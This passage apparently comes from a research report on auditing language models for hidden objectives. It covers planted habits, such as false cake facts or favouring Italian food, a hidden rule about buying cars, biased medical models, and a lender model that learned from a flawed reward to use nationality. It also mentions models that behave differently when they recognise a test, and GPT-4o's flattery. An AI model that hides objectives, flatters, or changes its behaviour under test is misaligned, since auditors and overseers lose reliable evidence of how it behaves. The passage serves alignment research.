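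A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Even a noise-free comparison between test domains can then miss a change that occurs only in real use. Hua and colleagues studied such a model in 2025.

### Planted objectives and ordinary ones

Auditing games measure how often auditors detect objectives that experimenters planted. Detection rates could differ for objectives that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which are the kind designers mostly worry about.

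Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' internal activity still found the habit far more easily in some models than in others. The habit was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the developer's normal preference training than when they added it afterwards. This suggests that published detection rates may be too high for unintended objectives, which arise during normal training. The models had only about a billion parameters, and most of the other differences between training methods did not hold across habits and tools.

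Planting an objective can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule about buying cars. The models had learned to answer only yes or no, and when the team asked one for an explanation, it gave none. The team then retrained the models with a method that preserved more of their general ability. After this, one tool for reading internal activity recovered the rule better, especially in the models whose ability had improved most.

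Making a model more realistic also does not always affect detection in the same direction. Among the medical models with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among those with a gender bias, those that remained better at ordinary conversation revealed less. These are correlations, and something else about the training could explain them. But they are evidence against applying a fixed discount to a benchmark score to estimate how often an audit would find an unplanted objective.

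A closer test would use a model that learned its objective from a flawed reward, as the lender in the loan experiment did when it learned to use nationality. The experimenters never showed the lender how to slant a summary, but they confirmed that it was using nationality. They could therefore give the model to auditors who know nothing about its training and still score the auditors' findings.
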